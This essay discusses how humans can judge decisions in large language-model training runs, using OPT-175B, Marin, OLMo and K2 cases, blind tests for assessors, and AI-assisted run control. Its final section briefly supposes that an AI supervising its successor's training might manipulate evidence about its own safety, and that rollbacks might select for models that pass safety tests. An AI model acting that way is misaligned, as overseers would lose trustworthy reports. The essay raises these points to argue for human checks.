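Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases to control the pace of AI development. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would fall back on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let work continue. Companies might then carry on as before, with the reviewers' approval. He is criticising a system in which outside auditors assess models before deployment, which he thinks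 would often be too late. OpenAI's guidelines call for earlier intervention but still leave much to judgement because, as 卜 describes them, they don't specify how much reward hacking should stop a run.

A developer could remove some of that discretion by setting limits before training and filing them with an outside party. One such limit could be the maximum share of rewarded attempts found to be fraudulent in a random sample, which embedded evaluators could draw themselves. Choosing the limit would still take judgement, but the training team would have to choose it before knowing which limit would let the run continue.

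## The experience a reader of training runs needs

Limits agreed before training settle some decisions, but a large run soon produces cases that nobody wrote a rule for. An engineer then has to decide how far to roll back, whether to let a spike pass, or whether an odd curve means a broken machine. An assessor has to judge that decision later, usually with less experience of large runs than the engineer.

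Meta published an unusually full record of such decisions for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. It released its engineers' daily logbook so that other researchers could build on the work, as it explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. According to *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, the logbook has 114 pages and training lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The page estimates that the GPUs were training for only 52% to 59% of that time.

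### Two decisions in the OPT-175B run

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the loss sometimes diverged, meaning that it rose and did not come back down. The engineers looked in the log for something else that went wrong at the same moments and found two candidates. The activations in the model's last layer spiked in size, and a number called the loss scale crashed to zero.

The team needed a loss scale because they used FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds very small values to zero and can't hold anything above 65,504. To keep small gradients from vanishing, the software multiplies the loss by the scale before calculating the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same number. In the usual scheme, the software halves the scale and skips the update whenever a gradient overflows, so eight overflows bring a scale of 128 down to 0.5. A scale below 1 is a sign of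 serious trouble, because it means gradients overflowed even when the software wasn't enlarging them.

This gave the engineers a rule for choosing a restart point. They picked a checkpoint where the scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also lowered the learning rate, and the run recovered.

Anyone with the log can check the first half of that rule. The second half depends on what happens after the restart, so an engineer can only restart, watch the activations, and go back to an earlier checkpoint if they grow again. The rule also doesn't specify how much to lower the learning rate.

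The other decision was to replace AdamW, a version of Adam, with plain gradient descent, because the team suspected the optimizer. Progress soon stalled, and they switched back. They also reset the loss scale, which let the run recover from some divergences but not all, and moved to a newer version of the training software, which reduced the pressure on the activations. Because they made several changes in a single run and had no second run to compare it with, nobody can say how much each one helped.

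*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains unofficial notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the engineers. The team of five made about ten false starts in the first month. It had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate. A smaller model with 66 billion weights was even less stable than the large one, which few people would have predicted.

### How far to roll back

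A short rollback discards less work but is more likely to fail. Suppose going back 500 steps works half the time and going back 2,000 steps works nine times in ten. If attempts are independent, the short rollback looks better, because it takes two attempts on average, or 1,000 steps, while the long one uses about 2,200 steps.

Restarts from the same checkpoint are not independent attempts, as the K2-Horizon flagship's forty-odd failed restarts from step 200,500 suggest. Each failure makes it more likely that the checkpoint itself is the problem, and at some point the engineer should stop restarting from it. The K2 team chose not to cap repeated restarts in its software and left an engineer to decide when to stop. If each attempt ran until the monitor's next half-hourly check, forty of them would have taken about 20 hours.

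A cap on restarts would be easy to program, but deciding what should happen next is harder to automate because the right response depends on the cause. It may be to replace a faulty machine, skip a bad batch, or restart from an earlier checkpoint if the training state was vulnerable. An assessor who finds a long series of identical restarts should ask who was watching and what they thought the cause was.

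### Whether to let a spike pass

Experts sometimes disagree about the same curve. In 2025 the open-model project Marin posted the loss curve of its 32-billion-weight model, which had many spikes. Some people told the team that the run was doomed, while others, whom the team trusted, said privately that it was probably fine. The model recovered quickly from each spike and was well ahead of the project's earlier models at equal compute, so the team carried on. They tried stricter clipping and skipping outlying batches, but this had little effect.

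Then the loss spiked and did not return to its old level, though the spike was tiny compared with some that had done no harm. Skipping the step at fault did not help, and a different optimizer seemed to help only for a while. Finally, in the middle of the run, the team added QK-Norm, the rescaling inside the attention layers described earlier. The loss caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens, or roughly 200 steps, and settled slightly lower than before.

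The pessimists were right that the spikes pointed to a real weakness. Waiting still looks defensible, because the repair took so little training. But the team did not know beforehand that it would, and its trial runs at 22 and 70 billion weights had been smooth, so they gave no warning.

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, had a worse experience with a 70-billion-weight OLMo model in early 2024. Team members told the podcast Interconnects that the loss recovered quickly from each spike, but the spikes became more frequent until they ruined the run. The gradient norm also rose gradually, and training diverged whenever it reached 0.4. A lower learning rate, larger batches and different weight decay each delayed the failure a little.

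The team noticed both symptoms in its 7-billion-weight model too, although that model trained successfully. This meant it could test a change on the smaller model in about 12 hours. It also compared its set-up with that of Amber, an open model that had neither symptom, and found that the biggest difference was how the weights were set at the start. The team had adopted its method from another project because it gave better results over the first 100 or 200 billion tokens, but the 70-billion-weight model didn't stall until about 1.3 trillion tokens.

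*Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) observes that training usually continues normally when spikes recover quickly. OLMo is an important exception, and a reader would have caught it only by looking at how often the spikes occurred as well as their shape. The warning level of 0.4 generalizes much less well because it came from one model with one set of settings. An assessor who applied it to another run could easily raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

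### When an odd curve means faulty hardware

OPT's hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines in two months. In a manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. A chip that keeps working but returns wrong numbers is harder to identify than a machine that stops. ZenML's *Meta's Hardware Reliability Framework for AI Training and Inference at Scale* (2025) summarises Meta's finding that such silent errors can make training diverge without obvious symptoms.

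It is tempting to blame a spike on a hardware failure that happened at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that a cluster of 16,384 GPUs has a failure every three hours. If failures strike at random, the chance that at least one falls within half an hour of any given moment is

$$1 - e^{-1/3} \approx 28\%$$

Even if hardware never caused a spike, more than a quarter of spikes would occur near a hardware failure by chance. Stronger evidence of a hardware cause would be that the spike disappears when engineers replay the same steps on other machines and returns when they replay them on the suspect one.

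Hardware faults are harder to tell apart from bugs in the code when the equipment is new. When the OLMo project began, its AMD chips and the cluster they ran in were both new, and the team repeatedly had to ask whether a problem lay in its own code or in the machines. Before accepting "hardware" as the reason for a restart, an assessor should ask how long the cluster had been in service.

### Which parts of the skill are tacit

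Philosophers and sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratory scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. Written sources were not enough, and the only scientists who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. In a 2001 paper on measurements of sapphire crystals, Collins gave five reasons why tacit knowledge fails to pass from one person to another. All five seem to apply to training runs.

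| Why the knowledge doesn't travel | Example from training | What would help an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps it secret | Data mixtures, incident logs | Access |
| The owner doesn't realise that a newcomer needs to be told | Which number format the run used | Time with the engineers |
| Pointing works better than describing | The shape of a slow divergence | Labelled collections of curves |
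| Nobody knows that it matters | A copied setting that happens to work | Controlled experiments |
| The owner can't put it into words | A feeling that a curve looks wrong | Practice with feedback |

Much of what outsiders lack is probably information that developers keep secret. *K2-Horizon* notes that developers who release a model's weights rarely release the decisions behind it. A sufficiently open developer could publish this information in a day, and having it should not be mistaken for good judgment about training runs.

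Another large part of this experience can be written down once somebody has understood it. The OPT team used FP16 although the more forgiving bfloat16 was available, an oversight according to Teague's notes. Bekman and Foreman regard FP16 as one of two main reasons why a 104-billion-weight forerunner of the open model BLOOM kept diverging. For BLOOM itself, the developers changed the format, cleaned the data and added a normalisation layer, and training had only one spike. Bai and colleagues have given engineers a testable explanation for the folk remedy of lowering β₂.

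Some lessons appear only at full scale. When the K2 team tested learning-rate schedules on a model with 257 million weights, lowering the rate to zero gave a slightly better loss than stopping at a tenth of the peak (2.815 against 2.845). In the 70-billion-weight run, *K2-V2* reports, the loss stopped improving once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the team changed the schedule to hold it there. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a general form of the problem, in which one method is better for small models but another overtakes it at some larger size. It raises the question of how to compare methods at a scale where only one experiment is feasible.

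It is uncertain how much of this experience can't be written down. The OLMo team started with hundreds of pages of OPT and BLOOM logs and found them very useful, but its 70-billion-parameter run still failed. Part of the eventual fix came from regular conversations with the developers of Chameleon, a Meta model with similar problems. This resembles the case of Collins's lasers, although one case without a comparison can't show that the conversations were necessary.

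Research on nuclear weapons suggests that this kind of skill can be lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designers' judgement is as crucial as the physics. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone building a bomb would partly have to reinvent it. They recall in *The Independent* that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

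Written plans do help. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the atomic bomb with a detailed diagram (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996). The Soviet Union tested a copy four years later. Its engineers still had to learn how to build the bomb, but they also had to produce the plutonium, so we can't tell from the delay alone how much skill they lacked.

### How an outsider can learn

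Published guides are the easiest place to start. Google offers exercises, with answers, in which the reader looks at a faulty loss curve and chooses a remedy. For a loss that oscillates, the right choices are to remove bad examples, lower the learning rate, or try a tiny set of trustworthy data. Bekman and Foreman's collection covers much larger models. They warn that their explanations are often educated guesses, and that the batch before a spike usually contains nothing unusual because the trouble began many steps earlier. Foreman (2026) gave a course at Argonne National Laboratory, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, and spent about an hour of its roughly ninety minutes on keeping a run going.

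Open projects provide the next, harder exercises. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments with their logs and a one-line conclusion for each. One conclusion is that z-loss, the penalty on straying logits, can prevent logits from exploding late in training. Marin's *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* describes the case behind this conclusion, in which the loss of an 8-billion-weight model began to rise when the learning rate was very low. The team eventually connected the rise with the output layer's very large weights, tried z-loss in a short test, and then reran the phase successfully. A learner can look at the rising curve and write down a diagnosis before reading the explanation.

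That order matters because retrospectives make decisions look more obvious than they were. MacKenzie makes the same complaint about histories of technology, which usually make the winning technology look like the natural choice. The OPT paper covers the divergences in a few paragraphs, so a reader learns more from the logbook, which was written before anyone knew the outcome.

Logs seldom record why an engineer did nothing, but a learner on secondment can ask. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI could learn this way if they sat with the people on call. However, a run that rarely needs manual intervention offers little practice. OPT's engineers restarted by hand about once every two days, so a four-week visitor might have seen 15 or 16 restarts. Meta's later Llama 3 run, on 16,000 GPUs, had 419 failures in 54 days and recovered from about 99% of them automatically, so a visitor might have seen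 two in four weeks that needed a person.

#### Blind tests

Experienced readers can still have poor judgement, so assessors should be tested on runs whose outcome is known. The examiner cuts off a log shortly after something odd happens and asks for the probable cause, the chance of recovery and the best response. The pre-training logs of the K2-Horizon family alone contain about 1,300 flagged spikes and 105 rollbacks that could be used as test cases.

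Such a test has to include many more difficult cases than occur naturally, because otherwise a candidate who always answered "let it pass" would agree with the K2 engineers roughly nine times in ten. The difficult cases are also hard to score. They tend to lack a known answer, because once engineers have rolled back, nobody learns whether the loss would have recovered.

Testing candidates on small models with planted faults avoids that problem. An examiner could corrupt a batch in one run, set too high a learning rate in another, and make a chip return wrong numbers in a third. With four possible causes and 40 cases, guessing gives about 10 right answers, with a standard error of 2.7, so a candidate who gets 20 right is clearly doing better than chance. The result would be weaker evidence of skill at reading frontier runs, where some faults have no small-scale equivalent.

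Nearly all of this material is also about keeping the loss down. Someone could become excellent at rescuing failing runs without learning to recognise reward hacking, so an assessor needs to practise separately on reinforcement-learning transcripts, for which there are far fewer worked examples.

### Handing the work to AI

Software already makes the routine decisions, and on the largest clusters it has to. Epoch AI calculates that a system with a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes. It is still unclear whether AI can also make the decisions that engineers now debate.

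Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training 2*, built a system that lets people, scripts or language models change a run while it is in progress. It works as follows:

1. The training program declares which settings can change, within what range, and which actions are available, such as saving a checkpoint or stopping.
2. A person or a model submits a request, which joins a queue.
3. At a fixed point between training steps, the program checks the request, forces any number into the allowed range, and either applies the request or rejects it.
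4. A journal records who asked for what, when, and with what result.

The developer can hide dangerous actions from the language model. In the published July 2026 demonstrations, GPT-5.5 planned each run, adjusted it at intervals, and then wrote a short lesson for the next attempt. The first attempt at each task did not use the model.

| Task | Measure | Without the model | Best later attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
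| Sentiment classification | Loss (lower is better) | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Sentiment with mixed data sources | F1 score (higher is better) | 0.568 | 0.656 |
| Small GPT, separate rates for each layer | Loss | 5.346 | 5.055 |
| Small GPT, two optimizers | Loss | 4.797 | 4.429 |
| Number puzzles, by reinforcement learning | Accuracy on the hardest level | 3.2% | 23.2% |

The paper acknowledges that the scores are not a controlled comparison. Four of the tasks had ten later attempts and the fifth had seven. Even if ten attempts differed only by luck, the best would beat a typical one by about 1.5 standard deviations. The journals do contain signs of useful learning. On the number puzzles, one attempt began at the hardest level and stalled at 15.4%. The model proposed more exploration early on, and the next two attempts reached 20.8% and 23.2%.

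The demonstrations didn't compare the language model with engineers, and no such comparison seems to have been published for live training runs. They also let the model start again from scratch and apply the lesson, which an engineer on a frontier run can't do. A participant in the workshop that Teague attended compared a large run to a rocket launch, with one chance to get it right. Training also has to pause while the language model generates a reply, so a one-minute reply would leave a cluster of 16,384 GPUs idle for about 270 GPU-hours.

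#### The case for delegation

Few people will ever supervise enough large training runs to see most of the ways such runs fail. An AI system can read the OPT logbook, Marin's reports and the K2-Horizon logs before it monitors its first run, and it can track every layer's statistics continuously.

Delegation could also improve the evidence. Outsiders had to reconstruct the reasons behind the OPT team's decisions from its debates, whereas the *Interactive Training 2* journal keeps each request together with the measurements around it. It also records when the model was consulted and took no action. An assessor could look up why a spike was allowed to pass, although the stated reason, like an engineer's, might not be the real one.

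#### The case for people who can check it

*Interactive Training 2* keeps the learning rate within set limits, but a rate within those limits can still be a bad choice. The paper recommends approval gates, budgets and rollback policies when the stakes are high. A series of permitted changes can still do damage, for example if repeated rollbacks select for models that pass a safety test.

A model that supervises the training of its successor also has a conflict of interest. Anthropic has warned that AI systems might manipulate evidence about their own safety, and this warning applies directly to a system that both controls a training run and reports on it. A second AI system could check the first, but two similar models may overlook the same things.

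If MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies here, people will probably lose the ability to check training runs unless they keep practicing it. Once software handles nearly every incident, new engineers see only the few that remain, which are the strangest. People who only approve an AI's requests would get little practice forming their own views.

A reasonable division of work would let software handle hardware restarts alone and require a person's approval for any change to the data, the scoring or the accepted history. For a random sample of the other decisions, an engineer could write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The engineer and the AI could also take the same blind tests, which would need new logs or newly planted faults because the AI may have read how the public runs ended.
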